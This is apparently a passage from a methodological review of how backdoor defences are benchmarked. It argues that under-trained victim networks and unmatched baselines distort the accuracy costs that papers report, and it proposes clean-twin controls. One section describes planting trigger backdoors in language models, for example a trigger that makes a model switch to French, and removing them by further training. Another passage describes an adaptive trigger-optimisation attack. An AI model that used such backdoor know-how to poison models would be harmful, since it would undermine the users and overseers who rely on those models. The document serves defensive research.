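Fine-tuning lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.01 points, from about 91.6% to 90.6%, but lowered the unpoisoned twin's by only 0.13, from 93.7% to 93.6%. Most of the reported loss, 0.88 points, therefore appears only when the network was poisoned. SAU lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70, a difference of 1.31. Since the twin lost more accuracy despite having no backdoor to remove, the victim's 1.39-point loss cannot simply be the result of removing a backdoor.

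The victims started 2.06 points below the twins, so a defence that pulls both towards a similar final accuracy will reduce the victims' accuracy by less. The negative interaction therefore does not mean that removing a backdoor makes a network more accurate.

Some of the tares need careful interpretation. ABL finds almost no poisoned images in a twin's training set, so it makes the network unlearn clean images, which ruins the network. Its tare of 33 points reflects this failure rather than the defence's ordinary effect. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it first detects a backdoor, so its tare is zero for every twin that it correctly leaves alone. In Xu's own code, forcing the repair on clean twins gave a tare of 3.4 points. For adversarial neuron pruning, BackdoorBench chooses how much to prune based on attack success on the test set. On a twin, that figure is only noise, and the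 rule often prunes very little. With a rule that a real defender could use, the tare rises from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The drop a defence causes on never-poisoned networks also depends on how much clean data the defender has. For fine-pruning, it was 3.79 points with 1% of the training set and 0.28 points with all of it. Papers that allow different amounts of clean data can therefore report very different drops for the same defence.

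The tare is useful to someone who doesn't know whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the probability of one is *p*, the expected cost of running a defence is

$$(1-p) \times \text{tare} + p \times \text{reported cost}$$

For fine-tuning this is 0.13 + 0.88*p*, and for fine-pruning it is 1.05 − 1.27*p*. The two are equal at *p* ≈ 0.43. Below that, fine-tuning has the lower value, although fine-pruning looks lower in a table of reported values. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences whose ranking reverses in this way on BadNets, but none whose ranking clearly does so on WaNet or Blended.

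### Changing only the schedule

WaNet and BadNets differ in much more than their schedules, so comparing their tares would not isolate the schedule's effect. Xu's team therefore swapped the schedules and changed nothing else, training WaNet victims and twins with BadNets' cosine schedule, and BadNets victims and twins with WaNet's step schedule. They then put every network through three defences that involve fine-tuning, with eleven seeds for each combination.

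The table gives the twins' accuracy before any defence, the tare of each defence, and the average of the three. The last column counts the runs in which a defence removed the backdoor from the victim, excluding three WaNet victims in which the attack had not worked properly.

| Attack and schedule | Twin before defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Average tare | Backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
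| WaNet, never annealed (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50 | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 | 21 of 24 |
| WaNet, annealed | 94.18 | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets, annealed (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71 | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets, never annealed | 91.09 | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 | 15 of 33 |

The sign of the tare depends on the schedule, not the attack. All three defences raise a clean network's accuracy without annealing and lower it with annealing. This was true of 131 of the 132 runs, and the 95% intervals for all twelve tares exclude zero.

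Adding each tare to its twin's starting accuracy shows why, as the fine-tuned twins end at 93.5%, 93.7%, 93.6% and 93.4%. They started 3.1 points apart and finished 0.3 apart, so the tare is little more than the distance from the starting accuracy to a level that fine-tuning reaches regardless of the start. The low learning rate at the end of fine-tuning does not explain all of the gain, since about three quarters of the rise on the never-annealed WaNet twins came before the learning rate began to fall.

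On the WaNet victims, the three defences appeared to raise accuracy by 3.07 points under BackdoorBench's schedule. With annealing, the gain shrank to 0.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the apparent benefit came from the victims' unfinished training. The interaction changed little, from −1.30 to −1.03 points.

The last column also shows that the same three defences removed BadNets every time from annealed victims but less than half the time from never-annealed ones. Xu and colleagues did not set out to test this effect and do not explain it. Still, the difference is large, and it means that a victim's schedule can affect attack success after a defence as well as accuracy. It can also affect whether the attack works at all, because WaNet reached 90% attack success in 8 of 11 never-annealed victims and in all 11 annealed ones.

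### Replications and failed predictions

The reversal appeared again with other attacks, defences, datasets and networks. Negative tares in this table are gains in accuracy on a clean twin.

| Test | Never annealed | Annealed |
|---|---|---|
| BPP on CIFAR-10, average of the three defences | −2.01 | +0.87 |
| WaNet on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM (a variant of fine-tuning) | −2.14 | +1.09 |
| Fine-tuning on VGG19-BN, a different kind of network | −2.30 | +2.09 |
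| WaNet on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | −4.54 | +0.34 |
| WaNet on CIFAR-100, fine-pruning | −2.95 | +4.41 |
| Blended on CIFAR-100, average of the three defences | −5.23 | +2.76 |

Annealing raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by 6.0 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Blended is the most useful of these cases because BackdoorBench normally anneals its victims, and the gain appeared only when Xu's team removed the annealing. The tare could not be tested on Input-Aware because none of its twins was clean enough, but annealing did raise its victims' accuracy from 91.2% to 93.1%.

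The tare does not change sign for every defence. On WaNet twins, it rose from −0.15 points on never-annealed networks to +2.88 on annealed ones for SAU, and from +0.23 to +5.00 for I-BAU. Like fine-tuning, SAU brings networks to a particular level, but a lower one, about 91.4%. I-BAU has no such level, and Xu and colleagues cannot explain more than half of the change in its tare.

The team wrote down predictions before most of these runs, in dated files on their own system rather than in a public registry. For the main experiment they already knew the results under BackdoorBench's own schedules. The predictions about the sign of the tare mostly held. Many of those about a fixed final accuracy failed:

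- On CIFAR-100, fine-pruned twins ended as much as 5 points apart, so fine-pruning has no single level there.
- On VGG19-BN, the defended twins stayed 1.7 points apart, more than the team had allowed for.
- SIG, a clean-label attack, damages its victim so badly that accuracy starts 9 points below the twin's. Fine-tuning and NAD recovered much of this, but the victims still ended about 3 points below the twins.

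The team also wrongly expected that fine-tuning would need 20 to 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 to bring differently trained twins within a point of each other. Five epochs were enough. At a rate of 0.0001, the twins were still 1.4 points apart after 50 epochs. Annealing did not reverse the sign of the tare at any length tested. Whether a defence makes up for a poorly trained victim can therefore depend on its learning rate as well as its length.

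The team also ran the experiment at poisoning rates of 5% and 1%. At 5%, annealing again turned an apparent gain on BadNets victims into a loss (from a 2.7-point gain to a 1.4-point loss for fine-tuning). At 1%, BadNets did not work in any of the ten victims, and WaNet worked in only two of five without annealing. Each of the four predictions covered both rates, so the team counted all four as failures, even though the 5% results agreed with them.

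The team excluded one SAU run on annealed BPP twins after seeing that its accuracy had collapsed to 50.6%. This decision deserves more suspicion than these failures. The average tare is 2.4 points without that run and 10.7 with it. The team reports both averages, and the main experiment does not depend on either.

### A second toolkit

All the schedule results so far come from BackdoorBench. To check that they did not depend on its code, Xu's team used BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit with its own attacks, training code and defences. Its WaNet example trains for 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 150 and 180. The team trained one set of networks for only 100 epochs without moving those reductions, which repeats BackdoorBench's mistake. They trained a second set for 100 epochs with reductions at epochs 50 and 75. Both sets trained for the same number of epochs, so any difference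 between them comes from the schedule.

The difference was larger than in BackdoorBench. The twins reached 82.8% without annealing and 91.4% with it. The table gives the tares over five seeds.

| BackdoorBox defence | Never annealed | Annealed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, default settings | −6.10 | +0.01 |
| NAD | −7.23 | +0.81 |
| Pruning without further training | +3.44 | +1.69 |

Pruning is the control because it involves no training, so it cannot make up for incomplete training in the original run. It lowered accuracy under both schedules, which is good evidence that the gains from fine-tuning and NAD come from the additional training they involve.

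None of the BackdoorBox defences removed WaNet in any of 40 runs, but fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the never-annealed victims by 8.2 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy column might think fine-tuning was a very successful defence. The team's BadNets runs in BackdoorBox gave much the same tares, and only pruning removed that backdoor, in 5 of its runs.

Three predictions failed in this toolkit too, because the team expected fine-tuning to make annealed twins slightly worse, as it had in BackdoorBench. Instead, it barely changed them. The gain from fine-tuning unfinished networks carries over between toolkits better than the small loss from fine-tuning finished ones.

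### How much of the cost comes from removing the backdoor

It is tempting to subtract the tare from the reported cost and call the remainder the price of removal. Xu and colleagues argue that this would be wrong, because the victim and the twin start from different accuracies. Write *g* = *T* − *V* for the gap between them before the defence. After the defence the gap is

$$T_D - V_D = \text{interaction} + g$$

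For fine-tuning on BadNets this is 0.88 + 2.06 = 2.94 points. The interaction excludes the initial gap and the final gap includes it, but neither isolates the effect of removing the backdoor. A better comparison would use a network without a backdoor that starts at the victim's lower accuracy. To get one, a researcher has to make a clean network worse, and the result depends on how they do it.

The team tried two ways of making networks start below their twins, using their own ResNet-18 networks and eight seeds. In the first, they gave false labels to 1% or 3% of the training images. With 1%, the initial gap was 0.38 points and the interaction was −0.28. With 3%, the gap was 1.21 points and the interaction was −0.65. There was no backdoor to remove, so any interaction must come from the initial gap and the way it arose. In the second, they trained on only 90% or 75% of the images. The gaps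 were similar, at 0.38 and 1.12 points, but the interactions were +0.01 and +0.25.

The disagreement probably arises because clean fine-tuning can undo the harm from false labels but cannot replace what a network failed to learn from missing images. The gap therefore closes during the defence for networks trained on false labels, but mostly remains for those trained with missing images. The poisoned victims in these tests behaved more like the networks with missing images.

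The choice makes a large difference in BackdoorBench, where the gap is 2.06 points. Averaged over the seven defences other than ABL, the reported cost is 2.34 points and the interaction is 0.36, or 15% of it. If the gap acts like one caused by false labels, the share due to removal rises to 64%. If it acts like one caused by missing images, the share is −3%. Both figures extend measurements from small gaps to a much larger one, and from one set of networks to another, so neither is reliable. The tare avoids this problem because it uses only the twin. Xu's team therefore recommend printing it beside the reported cost, without adjusting the reported cost itself. (They also propose an estimator that does without a matched twin.)

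### Rankings and claims of improvement

The victim's starting accuracy drops out when two defences repair the same victim. If defence *A* leaves it with accuracy *V*ₐ and defence *B* leaves it with *V*ᵦ, the difference between their reported costs is

$$(V - V_A) - (V - V_B) = V_B - V_A$$

A claim that a defence improves on no defence depends on *V*ₐ − *V*, in which no terms cancel. Much of the improvement can then come from a victim that starts too low, and Xu's team found two published papers that base such a claim on victims that were never annealed. Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness. Fine-tuning appears to reduce accuracy on BadNets and increase it on WaNet, largely because BackdoorBench anneals only one of the two victims.

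However, the cancellation assumes that *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ stay the same when the schedule changes, and it does not cover attack success. I-BAU does not bring networks to a fixed level, so its final accuracy can move relative to that of other defences. Fine-tuning also often fails to remove the backdoor from BadNets victims trained without annealing. In BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating, it ranked third of eight defences on annealed BadNets victims and last on never-annealed ones. On WaNet, annealing changed the order of only 3 of 28 pairs of defences, and none of those changes was clear from seed to seed. Testing defences on the same victim gives a fair ranking for that victim, but the ranking may not hold for a victim trained on a different schedule.

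### Further training in language models

The same question arises for language models, where removing a backdoor usually means more training. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put backdoors into six models from three families. For example, one trigger made a model switch to French, and another made it write in capitals. They inserted the backdoors into most of the models by training them for 50 more steps on web text, 1% of it poisoned for each backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 more steps on text in which the normal continuation followed the trigger.

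A control with 20 training steps on clean text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the removals. Comparison with the control also shows how much the removal training lowers scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table below gives these scores, with the range over the different removals in the last column.

| Model | Original | After inserting backdoors | Clean-text control | After removing one backdoor |
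|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5–69.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.7–54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1–62.7 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5–49.9 |

After removal, Qwen3-8B scores about 5 points lower than the original model but at most 0.4 points lower than the control. For Gaperon-8B, a comparison with the original would suggest that removal improves the model by more than 6 points, but the control shows the same rise. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop that Qwen3-8B shares with its control to "the cost of continual pretraining itself".

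The control supports that explanation for the removal stage but doesn't fully establish it for the larger drop, which came earlier, when the models were trained on the poisoned text. Because the control starts from the backdoored model, it already includes any effects of the poison. A clean control would start from the original model and receive the same 50 steps without poison, followed by the same removal training. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it stayed constant after a short warm-up instead of being annealed during the further training.

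Xu and colleagues trained twins without the backdoor in a small exploratory test on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over eight seeds, two defences lowered MMLU by an average of 11.5 points on the backdoored models and by about 10 points on the twins, a difference of only 1.4 points. The 10 points are not a typical loss, because the defences used settings too damaging for practical use after less damaging ones had failed to remove the backdoor. The test does show that further training can cause most of the reported loss even in a language model that never had a backdoor.

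## Surveys of defence papers and audits of shared benchmarks

Close reading of individual papers revealed the faults described so far. Checking many papers in the same way shows how common those faults are. Abad and colleagues checked 183 papers on defences, and Xu's team checked 48. BackdoorBench needs a separate audit because its designers' choices affect everyone who uses it.

### What 183 defence papers report

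Abad and colleagues read the defence papers from nine leading security and machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2025 and added two popular defences published elsewhere. Nearly 60% of the papers propose post-training defences. Another 33%, or about 60 papers, propose training-time defences, in which the defender trains the network and can choose its initial weights.

About 80% of the papers come with source code, where readers can often find the training settings. Only about 5%, or roughly nine papers, report execution time. Most do not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although the share that does has grown. Clean accuracy appears in about 48% of the papers from machine-learning conferences and 39% of those from security conferences, while attack success appears in 65% and 80% respectively. Some of these papers propose methods that only detect poisoned images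 or models, so there is no repaired network to measure.

For each paper in their survey, Abad and colleagues recorded the architectures, datasets, attacks, poisoning rates and rival defences, and whether the defender knows the model's weights. They did not record where the starting weights came from, how long training ran or what schedule it followed, so readers cannot tell from the survey how many papers compare a pretrained defence with a randomly initialised baseline.

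Abad and colleagues' own experiments, more than 3,000 runs on three datasets and four architectures, have the same gap. They do not state the starting weights, but their transformer, ViT-B/16, had almost certainly been pretrained. It reached 91.1% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, while the three convolutional networks reached between 72% and 79%. A transformer trained from random weights on 50,000 small images normally does worse than a convolutional network. Abad and colleagues found that many defences did worst on the transformer on CIFAR-100 and attributed this to its architecture, but their results can't rule out pretraining as the explanation.

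### Defences applied to clean networks

Their runs on unpoisoned data are more useful here. The table gives the average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 for six of the defences. With no defence, the average over the four architectures is 79.9%. PDB is a training-time defence that plants a second, protective backdoor in the network.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Difference from no defence |
|---|---|---|
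| ABL | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| PDB | 71.6 | −8.3 |
| NAD | 68.3 | −11.6 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | −24.6 |
| CBD | 44.1 | −35.8 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | −40.3 |

The differences are rough because the averages exclude failed runs. BadExpert, which looks for triggered inputs, appears to raise accuracy to 82.4%. That is almost exactly the undefended average of the three networks other than VGG-19, so a missing VGG-19 run would explain the whole gain. But leaving out any one network changes the undefended average by less than 4 points, and most of the losses in the table are much larger.

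These losses are also far larger than the tares that Xu's team measured on CIFAR-10, where clean twins lost 0.3 points under NAD and 5.7 under I-BAU. Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its official code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several defences can do. CIFAR-100 is harder than the dataset for which most authors chose those defaults. Some of the loss may have nothing to do with protection. For example, a training-time defence that started the transformer from random weights would lose the benefit of pretraining.

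ABL gives the oddest result, since it didn't reduce the accuracy of clean networks here but lowered that of the clean twins in BackdoorBench by 33 points. The loss evidently depends on the dataset, the code or the settings. The undefended runs also need checking, because the ResNet-18 on ImageNet reached 57.7% accuracy without an attack and between 63.8% and 65.2% with one. Poison is unlikely to add six points of accuracy, so a defence measured against that clean baseline would look better than it should.

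Four pieces of their advice bear on unequal training:

- Report execution time beside that of training without a defence, on the same hardware.
- Report clean accuracy when the defence runs with no backdoor present.
- Repeat the runs and report the spread. (In their own ten repeated trials, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.)
- Give each defence the same tuning effort, or leave all of them at their defaults.

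Reporting how long each defence takes would have made DBD's long pretraining obvious, but it would not reveal that a network starts from downloaded weights, because someone else did that training. The recommendations do not include reporting the starting weights.

### What BackdoorBench holds fixed

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives all defences the same poisoned data or the same victim model for a given attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. Its supplementary material lists the other shared settings. Post-training defences get clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The default on CIFAR-10 is 100 epochs with a cosine schedule for both victims and defences, and every run in the main results uses the same random seed.

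Wu and colleagues ran each defence with the settings its original paper recommends. Where a paper recommends none, they looked for settings that roughly reproduce its published results and kept those for every other test. They did not search for the best settings of each defence. They argue that results from an exhaustive search would mean little in practice, because nobody has a rule for choosing the settings, and that sensitivity to settings should itself count when judging a method.

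Models trained for the same number of epochs can take very different numbers of gradient steps. Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs, in batches of 256, takes about 1,000 steps. Training the victim model on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, in batches of 128, takes about 39,000. Some defences also train in several stages. NAD first trains its teacher for 10 epochs, while ABL divides its training into stages of 20, 60 and 20 epochs.

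DBD departs furthest from the shared budget. BackdoorBench keeps its 100 epochs of self-supervised pretraining and 10 epochs of last-layer training. The semi-supervised stage has no setting of its own, so it presumably runs for the default 100 epochs. With the relative costs from the DBD paper, this comes to

$$4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 10 + 2 \times 100 = 606$$

supervised-epoch equivalents, about six times the undefended network's 100. In the original paper the ratio was 3.9. No other defence gets the self-supervised weights, and neither does the undefended network, so the standard protocol leaves *Q*(∅, *s*₁, *b*₁) unmeasured as well.

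The extra training helped DBD little on CIFAR-10, as measured by clean accuracy and attack success. BackdoorBench poisoned 10% of the data and used a PreAct-ResNet18, which is similar to the ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defence, BackdoorBench | DBD, BackdoorBench | DBD, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 89.7 / 1.3 | 92.4 / 1.0 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 69.9 / 100.0 | 92.2 / 1.7 |
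| WaNet | 91.3 / 89.7 | 80.9 / 6.6 | 91.2 / 0.4 |
| Clean-label | 84.6 / 99.9 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 0.0 |

BackdoorBench poisoned more of the training data than Huang and colleagues did and used a stronger Blended trigger, which may explain why the Blended attack succeeded. These differences don't explain the clean-label result very well. At a 10% rate, a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 has to poison every image in the target class, and even the undefended network loses accuracy. DBD loses another 23 points, even though the attack fails completely. The shared settings, or this implementation, probably suit DBD badly. A common protocol can handicap a method that needs a large training budget, so DBD's low score in BackdoorBench is weak evidence that its pretraining is useless.

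### Pretrained weights in the benchmark

The extended 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues covers 12 attacks, 16 defences, four architectures and four datasets, in 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. Its eight analyses are of the choice of images to poison, the poisoning rate, changed triggers at test time, trigger visibility, architecture, the shape of the loss around the trained weights, sensitivity to settings, and how fast networks learn poisoned images. None includes the same architecture trained from both random and pretrained weights.

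The benchmark nevertheless includes pretraining. In 2022, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 on poisoned CIFAR-10 and reported 96.56% accuracy on clean data. The 2024 paper gives exactly the same figure for this architecture, so its model was very likely pretrained too. It gives 93.65% for PreAct-ResNet18, but comparing the two rows mixes the effects of architecture and pretraining.

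This affects the 2022 conclusion by Wu and colleagues that defences effective on convolutional networks may not suit transformers. They found that fine-tuning cut the success of BadNets on the transformer from 94% to 9%, but also cut clean accuracy from 94.6% to 42.0%. However, they had kept the settings used for the other networks, and large gradient steps can damage pretrained features. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) reports experiments on the same architecture with Tiny ImageNet, twice the share of clean data and a lower learning rate of 0.001. Fine-tuning then cut the success of BadNets from 99.8% to 5.9% and clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. The dataset also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the learning rate, but it makes the learning rate a more likely cause of the accuracy loss than the architecture.

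There is also no sign that pretraining makes up for a poor schedule. On the public leaderboard, three attacks train their victim models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without annealing, and these models are less accurate than the other attacks' victims. Xu and colleagues put the gap on CIFAR-10 at 2.1 points for the PreAct-ResNet18 and 4.9 points for the transformer. On CIFAR-100 the gaps are 6.3 and 10.0 points. These figures come from single runs.

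### Victims that many papers share

BackdoorBench also publishes its victim models. A user picks a dataset, architecture, attack and poisoning rate, and downloads the poisoned data and the trained weights. Wei, Liu and Zha took most of their victim models from this collection and said they did so to make the comparison fair.

Sharing victim models improves comparisons of post-training defences, because every method starts from the same trained weights and nobody can favour a new defence by training a convenient victim for it. However, their defects also affect every study that uses them.

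Wei, Liu and Zha propose D3, a defence that fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean images. It moves selected weights as far as possible from their backdoored values while keeping the classification loss low. The table compares CIFAR-10 accuracy after D3 with the undefended accuracies in BackdoorBench's 2022 supplement, assuming both were measured on the same backdoored models.

| Attack | Victim | After D3 | Change |
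|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 | 90.77 | −0.55 |
| Blended | 93.47 | 92.29 | −1.18 |
| Low-frequency trigger | 93.19 | 92.37 | −0.82 |
| SSBA (a separate trigger for each image) | 92.88 | 91.85 | −1.03 |
| WaNet | 91.25 | 93.31 | +2.06 |
| Input-Aware | 90.67 | 92.96 | +2.29 |

D3 raises accuracy only on the two victims whose learning rate never dropped, and lowers it by about a point on the others. Low starting accuracy alone would not explain this pattern, since the BadNets victim starts almost as low as the WaNet victim and D3 still lowers its accuracy.

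On Tiny ImageNet with the transformer, WaNet's victim again starts with low clean accuracy, at 62.7% against 74.0% for BadNets, but D3 lowers both by about 2 points. A short repair at a low learning rate may not be enough to finish the training there. In the same test, the low-frequency victim's trigger works only 3.8% of the time before any defence, so there is hardly a backdoor to remove, yet D3 still lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points. That drop is close to what D3 would cause in a model with no backdoor.

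Abad and colleagues want the field to keep a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. This would save a great deal of computation, since their own study took more than 170 days of computing time. But any mistake in a shared victim model or baseline would also persist much longer.

### How the rating treats a gain

BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER) goes up when attack success falls and down when clean accuracy falls, but a gain in clean accuracy leaves it unchanged. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%. In the 2022 results, fine-tuning the WaNet victim on CIFAR-10 cuts attack success from 89.73% to 17.10% and raises clean accuracy from 91.25% to 93.48%. The drop in accuracy is −2.23 points, which the formula replaces with zero:

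$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.7263 - 0 + 1\right] = 0.863$$

Had accuracy stayed at 91.25%, the score would be the same 86.3%. Without the clipping it would be 87.4%.

This rule sensibly denies a defence credit for accuracy that has nothing to do with backdoors, but it also removes the sign that something is wrong with the victim. Xu's team calculated the rating's terms for five defences on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The clipping took effect in 13 of 15 cases with never-annealed victims and in none of the 25 cases with annealed victims that the attack had not otherwise damaged.

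When the team instead measured every accuracy loss relative to an annealed clean twin, each defence's average rating fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points, but the ranking of the eight defences did not change.

### Claims that depend on under-trained victims

Xu's team then asked how much the under-trained victims had affected published conclusions. They found 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and read in full the 48 that propose a defence against backdoors already in a model. For each paper, they checked whether any claim about clean accuracy fails, or loses its explanation, without the WaNet, BPP or Input-Aware results.

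Thirteen of the 48 papers reuse the benchmark's victim models, and the undefended accuracies they report match the leaderboard to two decimal places. In at least seven, standard methods such as fine-tuning and NAD appear to gain about 2 points on the affected attacks, but the papers don't comment on this. None of the 48 mentions that these models are under-trained. Only two, on TSBD and CGD, make a claim of no accuracy loss that clearly depends on these models.

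Two in 48 is a small count, and it comes from one coder whose judgements nobody checked. The team could not obtain another 11 papers. The audit covers only image classification papers that cite BackdoorBench, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The team also checked for only one fault, so a paper could compare a pretrained defence with an untrained baseline throughout and still pass.

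TSBD trains the victim to unlearn clean images, resets part of the network according to how its weights change, and then fine-tunes what is left. According to Xu and colleagues, the TSBD paper gives an average clean accuracy of 91.70% over eight attacks, against 91.34% with no defence. Without WaNet and Input-Aware, the TSBD average is 91.21%, slightly below the 91.46% with no defence. CGD uses the pretrained model CLIP to separate suspicious images from clean ones, and fine-tunes the victim on the clean ones. The CGD paper reports a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet and attributes it to the unlearning of poisoned samples.

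Xu's team ran both methods with their released code on WaNet victims and their clean twins. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, with gains positive. Each row comes from five seeds, except that each method's results omit one never-annealed victim because the attack on it had failed.

| Method | Victim's schedule | WaNet victim | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBD | never annealed | +2.90 | +1.11 |
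| TSBD | annealed | −0.43 | −2.59 |
| CGD | never annealed | +3.69 | +2.43 |
| CGD | annealed | +1.00 | −0.41 |

TSBD and CGD both raise the accuracy of a backdoor-free twin network before it is annealed and lower it afterwards. The twin's gain before annealing is 38% of the backdoored network's for TSBD and 66% for CGD, so removing a backdoor cannot be the whole reason for the published gains. CGD may still raise the accuracy of an annealed backdoored network by one point, though the 95% interval for that gain just includes zero.

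The figure for TSBD depends on how much of the network it resets. The released code tries eleven values without choosing one, and Xu's team used the paper's printed default of 0.15. At 0.01 the never-annealed twin gains 1.93 points, at 0.25 it gains 0.24, and from 0.3 upwards it loses accuracy. After TSBD's first stage, the twin's accuracy is down to 45.7%, and the fine-tuning stage brings it back to 92.6%. Most of TSBD's final accuracy thus comes from ordinary further training. (Both methods do remove the backdoor from every victim in these tests, so the dispute is only about what that costs.)

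PDB is a harder case because it trains a new network instead of repairing the victim. Its average accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet with ViT-B/16 comes entirely from WaNet (+11.9 points) and BPP (+10.2), while accuracy falls for the other four attacks. A weak baseline is the most obvious explanation for the gain, although the victims' training schedule on Tiny ImageNet does lower the learning rate once. Xu's team did not retrain the victims, so its evidence on PDB is only a correlation.

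## How to design a matched comparison

Choosing a defence to deploy requires a different comparison from finding out why a defence works. Much of the disagreement about what makes a comparison fair comes from treating these as the same task.

### Whole pipelines or single components

One view is that a fair comparison tests complete pipelines, including any pretraining, because a user with an untrusted dataset wants the best final model. The other view is that a paper crediting a particular protective step must hold the rest of the training fixed, because any other difference could explain the result.

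A pipeline comparison can help a user choose a recipe, but it can't show whether one step of that recipe would help in another. A component comparison can show this, though the winner may be a poor choice in practice if the shared conditions suit none of the methods. It is a mistake to draw a conclusion about a component from a pipeline comparison, for example that a way of sorting images does not reduce accuracy.

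A pipeline comparison should report all the computation, clean images, downloaded weights and tuning runs that the user has to supply. It also needs an undefended pipeline that makes good use of the same resources, because a user with enough computation for DBD's training could use it to train an ordinary network instead. A component comparison should report the settings that all methods share and the result of switching off only the protective step.

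### Crossing starting weights with procedures

The component question calls for a factorial design, in which every procedure runs from every starting point. A small version has two kinds of starting weights and three procedures, all with the same poisoned data. These clean accuracies are invented:

| Starting weights | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
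| Self-supervised | 95.0 | 93.5 | 92.5 |

Suppose the designers of defence A pretrain their own network and train the baseline from random weights. They publish a difference of 93.5 − 94.0 = −0.5 points. The matched differences are

$$\text{random: } 91.0 - 94.0 = -3.0 \qquad \text{self-supervised: } 93.5 - 95.0 = -1.5$$

so the defence costs three to six times as much accuracy as the paper suggests. The gap between the two matched differences is the interaction:

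$$(93.5 - 95.0) - (91.0 - 94.0) = 1.5$$

Pretraining adds 1.0 point to the undefended network and 2.5 points to the network with defence A. Ablating pretraining only in the network with defence A would measure the 2.5 points but not the 1.0 point.

The published −0.5 can be correctly split as either −1.5 + 1.0 or −3.0 + 2.5. The −1.5 applies to a user who already has pretrained weights and the −3.0 to a user without them, so their average, −2.25, applies to neither user.

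The ranking of defences A and B depends on the starting weights. B is one point better than A when both start from random weights, but one point worse when both start from self-supervised weights. If A's designers test A from self-supervised weights and copy B's result from an earlier paper that used random weights, they will report a lead of 1.5 points for A.

Measuring the interaction takes about twice as many seeds per cell as measuring a simple difference with the same precision, because the interaction combines four cells instead of two. The schedule swap by Xu and colleagues has the same form, but it varies the learning-rate schedule instead of the starting weights.

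The self-supervised network has also had more training than the randomly initialised one. A third row can separate the effect of longer training from that of self-supervision by adding a network that starts from random weights and gets extra labelled training, using as much computation as the pretraining did. If this network also reached 95.0% without a defence, longer training alone could explain the gain.

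### Attack success in the same design

Attack success needs the same four cells, but the arithmetic is harder. In another invented example, a clean-label attack succeeds 96% of the time on an undefended network with random starting weights and 40% of the time on one with pretrained weights. With defence A, the rates are 20% and 2%. The published drop is 94 points, from 96% to 2%, but the drop between networks that both start from pretrained weights is only 38 points, from 40% to 2%.

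From pretrained weights, A lowers the attack success rate by 38 percentage points out of a possible 40, which is half the 76-point reduction from random weights. As a share of the successful attacks, A leaves 5% from pretrained weights and 21% from random weights, so by this measure it works better from pretrained weights. The interaction changes sign with the scale, which is a good reason to report all four rates.

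The attack also has to work on an undefended network before it can be used to test a defence. When Huang and colleagues moved WaNet to their ImageNet subset, its default warping grid gave an attack success rate of only 7%, even at increased strength. A much finer grid raised the rate to 96%. Changing the starting weights may also make an attack fail. The tester can keep the attack fixed to measure how the new weights affect it, or retune it until it succeeds equally often on both undefended networks to measure how well the defence works against an attack of a given strength.

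Public starting weights can also help the attacker. Huang and colleagues tested DBD against an adaptive attack in which the attacker trains a backbone like DBD's and optimises a trigger to make poisoned images cluster in its features. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with no defence and 1.0% of the time against DBD. They think it failed mostly because DBD trains its own backbone from a new random start, so the weights differ from those the attacker used. If every method in a comparison starts from the same downloaded encoder, the attacker can optimise the trigger on that encoder, so the tests should include this attack.

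### Ways to match the training budget

The size of DBD's advantage in training over the undefended CIFAR-10 network depends on the unit.

| Unit | No defence | DBD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Gradient steps | 78,200 | about 88,000 | 1.1 |
| Estimated computation, in supervised epochs | 200 | 786 | 3.9 |

The step count assumes that one MixMatch epoch is a single pass through the 25,000 labelled images in batches of 64.

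Matching epochs favours methods that use a lot of compute per epoch, such as SimCLR, and disadvantages defences that train on a small clean set, because their epochs contain few updates. Matching gradient steps favours methods that use a lot of compute per step. SimCLR processes 1,024 distorted copies of images per step in DBD, while ordinary training processes 128 images.

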